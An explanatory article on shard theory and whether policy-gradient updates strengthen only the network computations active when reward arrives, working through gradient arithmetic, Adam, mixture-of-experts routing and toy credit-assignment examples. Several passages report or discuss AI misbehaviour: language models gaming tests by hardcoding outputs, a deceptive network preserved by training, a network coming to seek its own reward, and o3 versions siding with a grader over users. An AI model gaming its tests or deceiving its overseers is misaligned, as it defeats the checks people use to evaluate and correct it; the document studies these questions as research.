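# Whether gradient updates reinforce only the neural computations active at the time of reward

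## What does it mean to say that reward strengthens the computations that came before it?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training an artificial neural network. The network acts, a scoring rule assigns the outcome a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions with good outcomes more likely. Developers have long used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and it is now a standard late stage in training language models. In 2022, the researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory, an account of how this process gives a learner its values. According to shard theory, reward strengthens the computations that led to it rather than giving the learner a goal to pursue, and the learner's values are the cumulative result of many such events. People in AI safety often reason from this account, but it is less clear how well it describes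 what a training algorithm does to a network.

### Networks and updates

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a text, into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each signal from the previous layer by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a signal based on the sum. Training changes the weights, of which a large language model has billions. When a network chooses among actions, its last layer gives each possible action a raw score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers use the word policy for the resulting rule, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, an action is the next fragment of text or, more loosely, a whole answer.

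Here, a computation is a step or chain of steps inside a network that uses some of the network's input to affect its output. It is active on a given input if it produces a non-zero signal. In most modern networks, activity is a matter of degree, because few signals are exactly zero.

Single neurons are a poor unit for describing what happens between a network's input and output, so researchers usually speak of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for some property of the input. It is often a direction, meaning a particular mix of many neurons' activity. In a robot's network, for example, one feature might appear whenever trash is in view. A circuit is a set of connected features and weights that together carry out one identifiable function. The trash feature, the weights leading out of it and the "grab" logit that those weights raise would make up a small circuit.

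Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition, because the features' directions don't have to be at right angles to one another. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Reading one feature then also picks up any other that is present, at half its value with the sign flipped, but this does little harm if the three rarely occur together. Because of superposition, a neuron no longer belongs to one feature and a weight used by one circuit may well be used by several, which causes much of the trouble with the shard-theory picture.

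Training can also change how a model represents a feature. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) track various traits of a language model through reinforcement learning, measuring some of them as directions in its internal activity. They warn that training may rotate the direction that represents a trait, so they trained only the layers above the one they measured. A claim that reward strengthens a computation therefore needs some account of what makes it the same computation after the weights below it have changed.

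The algorithms at issue make policy-gradient updates. After a run of T steps, the simplest version changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ is the list of all the network's weights, and Δθ is the change to that list. At step t, the network takes action a_t in situation s_t, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the policy's probability of taking that action. The gradient, ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t), has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises as the weight increases. The advantage, A_t, is how much better the outcome of the action was than the outcome expected in that situation. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

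Soubki and colleagues used a version that calculates the expected outcome from the model's other attempts at the same question. Their model answered each arithmetic question eight times. Suppose that two answers are right and earn 1 while six are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25, before any rescaling.

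Reward enters the formula only through A_t, a single number that multiplies the whole gradient. The formula has no term for a computation, let alone for a thought or a reason. Rewarding an action makes it more likely, but which of the internal computations that produce it grow stronger depends on the gradient, and so on the network's state when it acted. The formula alone therefore doesn't establish that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and that claim needs either a derivation or empirical evidence.

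### Where the claim comes from

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, applies the theory to people. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates and sets off credit assignment, the process that traces a reward back to what led to it. Credit assignment strengthens and generalises the thoughts that came before the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This produces a shard, which is an influence on decisions that activates only in some contexts. Udell and Noosphere89 extend this account to artificial networks in the Alignment Forum's reference entry on shard theory. They write that when a shard leads to reward, the circuits that implement it grow stronger, and the shard becomes more likely to activate again on similar inputs.

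Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes a human who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. While the AI tidies up, its network is presumably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so reward strengthens heuristics such as grabbing whatever the trash detector picks out near the centre of view. The network is not processing anything about the button at that point, so Turner argues that reward does not train the AI to seek button presses, even if it later learns what the button does. In a second example, a person eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and credit goes to thoughts like "the pizza shop is nearby". Had the person been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, those thoughts would also have received some of the credit, and the person would have come to care slightly more about reward itself.

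In the essay's first version, Turner called reward the "antecedent-computation-reinforcer" and wrote in the next sentence, "Reward reinforces those computations which produced it." These claims differ because a computation can come before a reward without helping to produce it. The essay's argument depends more on the second claim than on the first.

### How the wording changed

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that the sentence read like a claim about all possible reinforcement learning agents, maybe even a definition, and that if so he probably disagreed. He cited a remark by the blogger Nostalgebraist that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, not a technique for solving it. The algorithms that fit the statement are too varied for any claim to hold for all of them. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, gave an example in which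 the same reward signal trains a model to predict reward, and a system plans with that model and so behaves much more like a reward maximizer. In that system, reward improves the model's predictions and need not strengthen the computations that chose the last action.

Byrnes did expect Turner's description to fit the algorithms that eventually lead to human-level AI, since he knew of no other type of technique that works as well. Oliver Sourbut doubted this because the description seemed to him to leave too little room for planning and for deliberate, forward-looking exploration.

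Turner edited the essay on 15 November 2022. In a note on the change, he wrote that his old account, in which reward reinforces the computations that came before it in policy-gradient methods, "is not true in general." He later softened the note to say that reward's role is not limited to reinforcing existing computations. In the revised text, reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and so chisels "cognitive grooves" into the agent. In a reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he called the earlier emphasis often roughly accurate, but "imprecise/wrong". In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. This restriction gives up the general claim and so largely answers Byrnes's objection.

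The most important change is to Turner's argument about agents that do not think about reward before getting it. He had first argued that such an agent will not become an optimizer of reward, because credit assignment would find no reward-directed computations to reinforce. The revised passage describes a network with activity for "pizza consumption predicted to be rewarding" and, separately, activity for a motor routine. Credit assignment might connect the two into a new motivational circuit, though Turner still regarded this as the less direct path. A process that can make new connections does more than strengthen existing computations, so Turner could not infer, as he first had, that an agent without reward-directed computations would not later come to value reward. Near the end of the essay, however, he still writes that what reward really does "is reinforce computations which lead to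 it".

Chris van Merwijk, in his collected Alignment Forum comments, thought the point correct but not new. He co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which another of its authors, Evan Hubinger, discussed on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). The paper concerns trained networks that themselves optimize for goals, which may differ from the ones their developers selected for. Turner complained that it calls reward functions "objectives", which hides what reward does. Van Merwijk answered that this was a matter of terminology. In the paper's story of deception, a network with its own goal understands the training process, and training reinforces the network because of that understanding. He argued that this story makes no sense unless one sees training as reinforcing computations that are already present, an idea he called "completely core" to it. The same premise has supported both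 an alarming forecast, that training will preserve a deceiver, and a fairly comforting one, that training will not by default produce a seeker of reward.

By 2025, language models were often gaming their tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs, and people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) answered that finding an unintended solution to a task is different from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. He did withdraw one argument, which had three premises: reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, a primary goal has to form early in training, and a system early in training doesn't know about reward. The third premise is false for language models, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner kept the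 first premise but used it to argue in the other direction, that training can reinforce thoughts about reward that are already in the network.

### What people predict with it

According to *Shard Theory: An Overview*, the programme's aim is to explain how reinforcement schedules relate to the values that agents learn. If reward does strengthen the computations that came before it, one can predict the values a network will learn from what it was computing when it earned reward.

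The debate in the comments on Turner's essay shows how much such forecasts depend on details. Christiano argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world does better by choosing the actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select the first policy over time. Wei Dai described how this could happen. A network that receives its own reward as an input becomes curious about the number and at some point considers whether to try to raise it, and a slight change to the weights then makes the answer "yes" more likely. Pope replied that policy-gradient training does not look ahead in this way, and that if the network never explores towards that answer, no gradient points there. The commenter Vaniver objected that if one weight sets how hard the network pursues reward, the update should increase it. Turner responded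 that this assumes the network already has such a setting. Many different changes to the weights would make the same action more likely, and simpler habits that the network learned earlier may leave hardly any gradient towards pursuing reward.

They did not settle the question, and the slogan could not have settled it, because either side could describe its own account as reward strengthening what came before.

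Newer forecasts use similar reasoning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that widely applicable patterns of thought may prevail because training reinforces them in more circumstances, while any extra machinery for scheming might weaken if training never uses it. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training lets reasoning about reward become dominant even when it starts out rare. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* studies "rich-get-richer" dynamics, where the state of the network before reinforcement learning affects what the training amplifies.

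*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also provides some evidence from a large training run. It compared four successive stages of OpenAI's o3 model from a run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. This fits Christiano's expectation better than Turner's 2022 view. It is compatible with Turner's 2025 view, though, because a language model has the idea of a grader from the start.

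### Three claims in one slogan

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* includes the claim that reinforcement leads "roughly" to a strengthening of the computations that precede it. The hedge is there partly because networks generalise, so a computation that earned reward in one context may also activate in similar ones. That is reasonable, but the hedge also makes the claim impossible to refute as worded. It contains at least three more precise claims, each of which could be false while the others hold.

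The weight claim is that an update changes only weights on pathways that were active when the network produced the rewarded action. This is a matter of arithmetic, and a single changed weight that was on no active pathway would refute it.

The cause claim is that an update strengthens the computations that caused the rewarded action. The difficulty here is the bystander computation, one that was active when the network took the action but did not contribute to it. If updates regularly strengthen bystanders, or pass over real causes, then the claim is false, and knowing why a network acted would be a poor guide to what it learns from the reward. (*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an experiment on a language model, bears on that last point.)

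Soubki and colleagues show something similar at the level of whole answers. They simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Reward depended on a hidden quality of the action, and some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward but was correlated with the quality. The trait became more common during training. When they made the correlation negative, the trait became rarer, and when no action had it, its frequency could not change. So correlation with reward was enough for a trait to spread, provided some actions had it at the start. However, the simulation is about which actions become common, and computations inside a network that don't contribute to the reward may or may not be strengthened in the same way.

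The scope claim is that an update changes behaviour only where the rewarded computation is active. It is false if an AI that has just earned reward for grabbing trash then acts at all differently in a room where its trash-grabbing computation is inactive. Turner was aware that updates spread, and in a footnote he connected the idea of reinforcing existing thoughts to the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically how a change in the weights affects behaviour.

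Shard theorists make the same claims about brains, but brains are not known to learn by gradient descent, so results from artificial networks apply to people only by analogy. The three claims need separate tests in artificial networks, which the following sections discuss. An update could change only active weights, consistent with the weight claim, and still alter the network's behaviour in unrelated situations that use the same weights.

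## Which weights does a single update change?

Of the three claims, the weight claim is the easiest to check, because the gradient of every weight has the same simple form. The claim holds almost exactly for one plain gradient step on a small network. It holds less well for large models, partly because few of their units are ever inactive and partly because their training software uses more than the latest gradient to update the weights.

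### The product rule

Training software finds gradients by backpropagation. It runs the network forwards to get an output, then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how strongly each unit affected it. Michael Nielsen's textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives the result for a single weight as a product of two numbers:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} = a_{\text{in}} \, \delta_{\text{out}}$$

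Here a_in is the activity of the unit that sends a signal through the weight w. C is the quantity that training raises or lowers, which in a policy-gradient update is the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. The error signal δ_out is the rate at which C changes as the receiving unit's total input rises, so it need not involve a mistake. The update multiplies the product of a_in and δ_out by the advantage and the learning rate.

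The error signals start at the logits. For the action that the network took, the error is one minus the action's probability, and for every other action it is minus that action's probability. Rewarding one action therefore also lowers the weights that lead from active units to all the alternatives. For a hidden unit j, the error comes from the units m that it feeds:

$$\delta_j = f'(z_j) \sum_m w_{mj} \, \delta_m$$

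The unit's total input is z_j, and the activation function f converts it into the unit's output. The slope of f, written f′, is how much the output changes when z_j changes slightly.

It follows that a weight has no gradient if its sender is silent or if its receiver does not respond to small changes in its input. It also has none if the receiver's response has no effect on the output, for instance because all the weights leading out of it are zero. The first two conditions go together in a ReLU unit, which passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. When its total is negative, the unit is silent and its slope is zero, so neither the weights into it nor the weights out of it change. (Most networks also have biases, numbers that a unit adds to its total whatever the input. A bias behaves like a weight from a sender that is always on, so it can change in any situation.)

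### The kitchen and the garden

Suppose an agent can eat or not eat, and three hidden units feed the logit of "eat". Each unit outputs 1 when it fires. The first fires only in the kitchen and the second only in the garden, and both have weight 1. The third fires whenever food is in view, as it is in both places, and has weight 0.

The update for such an agent goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*:

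$$\Delta w_j = \alpha \, r \, (y - p) \, x_j$$

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and x_j is the signal from unit j. The action y is 1 if the agent eats and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability of eating. This is the product rule again, with x_j as the sender's activity and y − p as the error at the logit.

In the kitchen, the logit is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1, so the probability of eating is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The agent eats and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1 and nothing subtracted from the reward, each weight changes by 0.269 times its unit's signal.

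| Unit | Signal in the kitchen | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 | +0.269 | 1.269 |
| Garden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Food in view | 1 | 0 | +0.269 | 0.269 |

The kitchen logit is now 1.538 and the probability of eating there is 0.823. In the garden, the logit has risen from 1 to 1.269 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.781.

The garden weight has not moved, as the weight claim predicts. The food weight shows that the claim is ambiguous. The food unit was active, but its weight was 0, so no signal passed from it to the logit. If a pathway counts as active only when a signal reaches the logit, this step refutes the weight claim. The claim holds if a pathway counts as active whenever the sender signals and the receiver can respond. That reading allows an update to create a connection where there was none, as Turner conceded when he revised his essay.

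The cause claim fails. The agent would have eaten with the same probability without the food unit, yet that unit's weight rose by as much as the kitchen unit's. The scope claim also fails, because the agent is now more likely to eat in the garden, where the kitchen unit is silent. Counting the food unit as part of the rewarded computation would save the scope claim, since the food unit is active in the garden too, but the rewarded computation would then include a part that did not cause the action.

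The same arithmetic applies one layer down, to the weights that make each hidden unit fire. The error at the food unit is the error at the logit multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight. That weight was 0 at the first meal, so the food detector did not change. At a second rewarded meal in the kitchen, the outgoing weight is 0.269 and the error at the logit is 0.177, so the error at the food unit is 0.048 and the detector starts to change.

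Williams also gives a version that uses the advantage instead of the raw reward. In that version, if the expected reward had been 1, no weight would have changed, however active its unit was.

### Small signals and full-sized steps

The example depends on signals that are exactly zero, which are rare in modern language models. Most of these models have replaced ReLU with smoother functions such as SiLU, which is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for a total input x. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted design is SwiGLU, which multiplies a SiLU signal by a second signal computed from the same input. Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral all use it.

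In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) compared ReLU and SiLU in language models with 1.5 billion weights. Exactly zero made up 94.8% of the activation function's outputs with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. They suggest that ReLU's locality is one reason it performs worse, since a unit whose total is negative on every input gets no gradient and stops learning permanently.

With SiLU, a unit's output can also be zero when its slope is not, and vice versa. At a total input of exactly 0, the output is zero but the slope is 0.5, so the weights into the unit can still change. At about −1.28, the output is about −0.28 and the slope is zero, so those weights don't change even though the unit is active. At −4, where a ReLU unit would be off, the output is still about −0.07 and the slope about −0.05.

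One might reply that small signals produce small changes, so the weight claim is still roughly right. That is true of plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which take steps of the form

$$\Delta w = \eta \, \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

where m̂ is a running average of the weight's gradient, v̂ is a running average of the gradient's square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The documentation of TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, describes Adam as "invariant to diagonal rescaling of gradients". In other words, if one weight's gradients were all a thousand times smaller, its steps would be about the same size.

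Suppose the food unit had sent a signal of 0.001 instead of 1. Plain gradient descent would have raised its weight by 0.000269. Adam's first step divides the gradient by its own size, so it would have moved the food weight by almost the full learning rate, as far as the kitchen weight. A gradient of exactly zero would still produce no step. So it takes both smooth activation functions and Adam to turn slight activity into a full-sized change. On later steps, v̂ also reflects the weight's earlier gradients, so if a unit is usually strongly active and only faintly active now, v̂ is large and the step stays small.

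*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers in reinforcement learning by training the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics. AdamW changed roughly a tenth of the weights by a detectable amount and plain gradient descent changed about 0.01%, with similar test scores. Adding momentum to plain gradient descent did not affect that share, while RMSProp, which has Adam's rescaling without its momentum, changed about 14%. This suggests that AdamW changes more weights because of the rescaling. Many of the other weights stayed the same because their updates were so small that rounding erased them. With exact arithmetic hardly any gradient would be zero, so an unchanged weight was not necessarily inactive. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that Adam enlarges some of these small updates enough to survive rounding.

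Many recent models use a different optimizer for most of their weights. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the open frontier models released since 2025 with published recipes mainly used Muon for their first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Muon rescales patterns of change across a block of weights rather than the change to each weight separately, but it too enlarges the weak patterns.

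### Changes that do not come from the current reward

Momentum is the running average m̂ in Adam's formula. At typical settings, it keeps 90% of its previous value at each step and adds 10% of the new gradient. If the agent had eaten in the garden one step earlier and earned a reward, the garden weight would keep rising during the kitchen update, even though the garden unit was inactive. Whether this happens depends on the software. In Keras, another machine-learning library, Adam applies momentum even to parts of a weight table that the network did not use on that step, according to the library's documentation. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) describes a version of AdamW that does not change weights on steps where they have no gradient.

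In reinforcement learning, this leftover momentum has little to do with the latest rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the directions of the momentum and the new gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They measured 0.997 when training a model to imitate example answers and −0.007 in reinforcement learning.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not it has a gradient. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input embedding gets a gradient of exactly zero at every step. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight decay shrank 250 such embeddings in the model OLMoE-1B-7B to a length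 of about 3 × 10⁻¹² by the end of training, although it removed at most 0.004% per step. None of those 250 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text.

Embeddings of unseen tokens did not vanish in models that use the same numbers to read a token and to compute its logit. In these models, an unseen token's embedding still gets a gradient at every step, because the error at its logit is zero only if the model gives the token zero probability. Liu and colleagues found vanishing embeddings of tokens that can occur in real text in 67 of 190 models that store the two sets of numbers separately, and in none of the 101 that share them. Reinforcement learning usually involves far fewer and smaller steps. At a learning rate of one millionth and the same decay setting, a thousand steps would shrink an idle weight by only 0.01%.

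Developers also limit the size of an update by measuring all the gradients together and scaling them down if the total is too large. The change in one weight then depends on the gradients of all the others. When Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu text, a single vanished embedding could produce a gradient so large that the total overflowed to infinity. Dividing by infinity set every gradient to zero. On about 20% of steps, the model learned nothing from the current text, and most of its weights moved only because of momentum from earlier steps and weight decay.

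A penalty for drifting from a reference model has a milder effect. Developers often add one to keep a language model close to its state before reinforcement learning. The version in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) measures how far the token probabilities of the model being trained have moved from the reference model's, on answers the trained model has just produced. After the first kitchen meal, such a penalty would pull the probability of eating back from 0.823 towards 0.731 by lowering the kitchen and food weights, whatever the reward. The garden weight would not change, because the penalty's gradient follows the product rule. DeepSeek uses a weak penalty, or none, in domains such as mathematics.

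### Updates that mix many situations

An update normally adds up gradients from many examples. If a batch contains meals in both places, both location weights can change, although each example contributes only to the weights active in it. Even one answer from a language model is a batch in this sense, because each token is an action with its own gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that combines reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences, so computations from unrelated tasks can change together.

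Mixing can also make learning more selective. Suppose the agent, with its original weights, eats once in the kitchen for a reward of 1 and once in the garden for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. The kitchen weight rises by 0.134 and the garden weight falls by the same amount. The two contributions to the food weight cancel out, so the bystander does not change.

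Large batches raise another problem with the phrase "active at the time of reward". DeepSeek's researchers generate many answers at once, then split them into several successive updates. By the second update, the weights have changed since the network produced the answers. The gradient depends on the network's activity when the training software runs an answer through it again, which may differ from its activity when it wrote the answer.

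### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest real example of the weight claim. In an ordinary (dense) language model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many alternative networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them and picks a few for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, where each token uses four and the other 124 do no computation for that token.

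*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) derives the gradients for a mixture-of-experts layer. An expert that isn't selected for a token contributes nothing to the layer's output for that token, so the token gives no task gradient to the expert's weights or to the router weights that score it. All 128 experts may still change in a single update, because different tokens in the batch go to different experts.

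Even in these models, an update can change router weights for experts that were inactive. Many developers add a load-balancing term to training, which discourages the router from overusing a few experts and sends a gradient to every expert's router weights on every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models with a billion weights, one with this term and one without. The average similarity between different experts' router weights, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, was 0.57 to 0.63 with the term, depending on the layer, and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. The second model balanced its experts by adding an adjustable number to each expert's score and raising it when the expert was underused. This number changes because its expert was inactive, the opposite of what we would expect if updates reinforced only active computations.

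Other parts of these models stay dense, such as the shared experts that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes alongside the ones its router selects. In that model's first few layers, a fixed formula assigns experts based only on the token's identity. An update therefore changes experts in those layers according to the words in the answer, regardless of what the model was using those words for.

Reinforcement learning can also send gradients to the wrong experts. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, which rounds numbers slightly differently. When two experts have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one is chosen. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had the model Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems and then ran the answers through the training program.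 About 10% of the routing decisions changed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Training would then have changed experts that had no part in producing the token, which directly contradicts the weight claim.

Their remedy is to record which experts the model used when it wrote each token and to force the training program to use the same ones. This halved the gap between the two programs' probabilities, making it nearly as small as in a dense model, and prevented training runs from collapsing. DeepSeek's researchers do the same and call it crucial for stability. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for large-scale reinforcement learning, includes it as an option, and *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it so that experts the model tries out while answering also receive the resulting gradients. In these systems the weight claim holds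 for experts because engineers enforce it. A drawback, according to *PR2* (2026), is that experts the router would start to select after later updates may get no gradient in the meantime.

### What counts as active in a transformer

Nearly all large language models contain transformer layers, which have no comparable switch outside the experts. Every token passes through every dense layer, and almost every signal is non-zero, although *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that current models concentrate much of their activity in a few units. The same is true inside a selected expert. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) found that most units there have very small gate values, and that keeping only the top 30% or so preserves most of the model's performance. Any cutoff between active and inactive units, such as this 30%, depends on how much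 performance one is willing to give up, and a gradient step applies no such cutoff.

When a layer processes an input, the product rule adds a multiple of that input's pattern of activity to the weights leading into each unit. This can change every weight in the layer without changing the layer's response to features whose directions are at right angles to the input. In the earlier example of three features that share two neurons, no two features are at right angles, so an update on one also shifts a unit's total input for each of the other two by half as much, in the opposite direction, even though neither was present.

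The weight claim is therefore correct about the part of a gradient step that comes from a particular action, as long as "active" means that the unit feeding the weight has a nonzero output and the unit receiving it can respond. This condition meaningfully restricts what reward can change in an unselected expert, but it rules out very little in the dense parts of a transformer, because almost every weight meets it on almost every token. Predicting what a model will learn would also require knowing how much each computation changes, and under Adam that can't be inferred from how active the computation was.

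## Does the credit go to the computations that caused the action?

Forecasts of what an AI system will value usually rest on the claim that credit goes to the computations that caused the action. For example, Puria (2026) writes in *Puria's Shortform* that highly rewarded behaviours reinforce the motivation behind them, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on. A single gradient step does not work this way. Many steps together come closer, but only if the training situations separate the computations that caused the action from those that merely accompanied it.

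### What a gradient measures

To test whether a computation caused an action, one would remove it and see whether the action becomes less likely. A gradient instead measures how much more likely the action would become if a weight increased slightly. When a unit feeds directly into a logit, the effect of removing the unit depends on its signal multiplied by its weight. The weight's gradient depends on the signal and the action's probability, so two units with the same signal get the same gradient even if their weights differ.

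Suppose the agent from the kitchen and garden example has one more unit, which fires when the agent is full and discourages eating. The agent is in the kitchen and full. The weights are 3 for the kitchen unit, 0 for the food unit and −2 for the fullness unit, and each unit sends a signal of 1, so the logit is 1 and the probability of eating is 0.731, as before. The agent eats and gets a reward of 1.

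| Unit | Weight before | Probability of eating without the unit | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3 | 0.119 | +0.269 | 3.269 |
| Food in view | 0 | 0.731 | +0.269 | 0.269 |
| Fullness | −2 | 0.953 | +0.269 | −1.731 |

The kitchen unit caused the meal, the food unit had no part in it, and the fullness unit made it less likely, yet all three weights change by the same amount. The food unit gains a link to eating, as it did in the earlier example. The fullness unit was active before the reward, but the reward weakened its inhibition of eating. The simplest version of the slogan, that reward strengthens whatever was active, can therefore be wrong even about the direction of the change.

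The claim that credit goes to the computations that caused the action is more accurate one layer down. The error signal at each hidden unit is 0.269 multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight, which gives 0.807 for the kitchen unit, 0 for the food unit and −0.538 for the fullness unit. The update therefore makes the kitchen detector respond more strongly and the fullness detector less strongly, and it leaves the food detector unchanged. So the weights inside a computation change according to the influence it already had on the action, but the weights that connect it to the action change even if it had none.

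The update also shrinks as the action becomes more certain, so plain gradient descent gives the most credit to units active during an unlikely action and almost none to units active during a nearly certain one. With a kitchen weight of 7, the logit would be 5 and the probability of eating 0.993. Each weight would then rise by only 0.0067, a fortieth as much, although the kitchen unit would be even more clearly responsible for the meal. If the agent had instead eaten despite a probability of 0.01, each active unit's weight would have risen by 0.99.

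The same thing happens to whole answers when the training algorithm compares several attempts at one question. If every attempt is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic grading, notes that groups of all-correct attempts are common.

These algorithms also give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model finds the solution after a long detour, the tokens of the detour get as much advantage as the step that solved the problem. A single update therefore credits computations that did not contribute to the solution, both within the network and across the answer's tokens.

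### Whether repetition corrects the credit

Researchers train on many situations, so it matters more what an update does on average. For a situation s and the actions a that the policy might take there, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \eta \, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

This is an average of advantage times gradient, in which each action counts as often as the policy takes it. For the agent that either eats or does not, the sum has two terms. It eats with probability p, which contributes the advantage of eating times (1 − p)x_j. It refrains with probability 1 − p, which contributes the advantage of refraining times −p x_j. Adding these up gives

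$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w_j] = \eta \, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\,p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{eat}} - r_{\text{not}})\,x_j\,\right]$$

where r_eat and r_not are the average rewards for eating and for not eating in that situation. The expected outcome that the algorithm subtracts to get the advantages is the same for both actions, so it cancels out.

A unit's weight therefore rises, on average, if the unit tends to be active where eating brings more reward than not eating. If two units always fire together and equally strongly, they get the same update every time, so repetition won't separate the unit that caused the action from the bystander. A bystander loses credit only in situations where it is active and the action brings less reward than the alternative. Its weight doesn't change when it is inactive, and doesn't change on average when it is active but neither action brings any reward.

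Adding one more situation to the kitchen and garden example shows this. After the first meal, the kitchen, garden and food weights were 1.269, 1 and 0.269. The agent now enters a shop with food on display, where the food unit is active and the two location units are inactive. Eating there brings a reward of −1 and not eating brings 0. The logit is 0.269, so the agent eats with probability 0.567. If it does, the food weight falls by 0.433 to −0.164, which more than cancels the undue credit from the first meal. The probability of eating in the kitchen therefore falls from 0.823 to 0.751.

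If the agent had not eaten in the shop, the reward would have been 0 and the simplest update rule would have changed nothing, so that rule can correct the agent only after it makes the mistake. A rule that uses advantages also changes the weights when the agent doesn't eat. The expected reward in the shop is −0.567, so not eating is 0.567 better than expected, and the food weight falls by 0.321.

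The food unit is the only unit active in the shop, so the correction can teach the network to refrain there only by making that unit's weight negative. If the agent keeps visiting the kitchen and the shop equally often and the updates are small, the expected food weight keeps falling past zero, while the kitchen weight rises to compensate. The food unit, which was previously a bystander, then becomes a cause of restraint.

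A fourth unit that fires only in the shop, with a starting weight of 0, would share the shop updates with the food unit. Every kitchen update then changes the kitchen and food weights equally, and every shop update changes the shop and food weights equally, so the food weight must equal the sum of the changes in the other two. In the long run, the agent also becomes as sure of eating in the kitchen as of not eating in the shop. Together, these two conditions fix the food weight at −1/3, and by then the updates are too small to move it much further. The food unit has lost its undue credit, but it keeps a small influence that comes from the starting weights and is unrelated to whether food predicts reward.

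Repeated attempts are much better at crediting the right actions than the right computations. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, so comparing the outcomes of different choices in the same situation shows the effect of the choice, as a randomised trial shows the effect of a drug. An irrelevant word in a language model's answer gains credit when the answer is right and loses it when the answer is wrong, so its credit averages out to zero. But the same input always produces the same activity, so the units that fire don't vary at random, and active computations can be told apart only by comparing different situations.

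Reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer is a partial exception. The model samples the tokens that make up each thought, so it writes a given thought only some of the time, and training can detect whether writing it helps. This does not apply to the activity inside the network that made the thought likely.

### Wrong rewards and random rewards

If averaging corrects accidental credit, training should survive a good deal of random error in the rewards. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of the incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of the correct ones, at random. The expected update then points in the same direction as with a perfect checker but is smaller by a factor of

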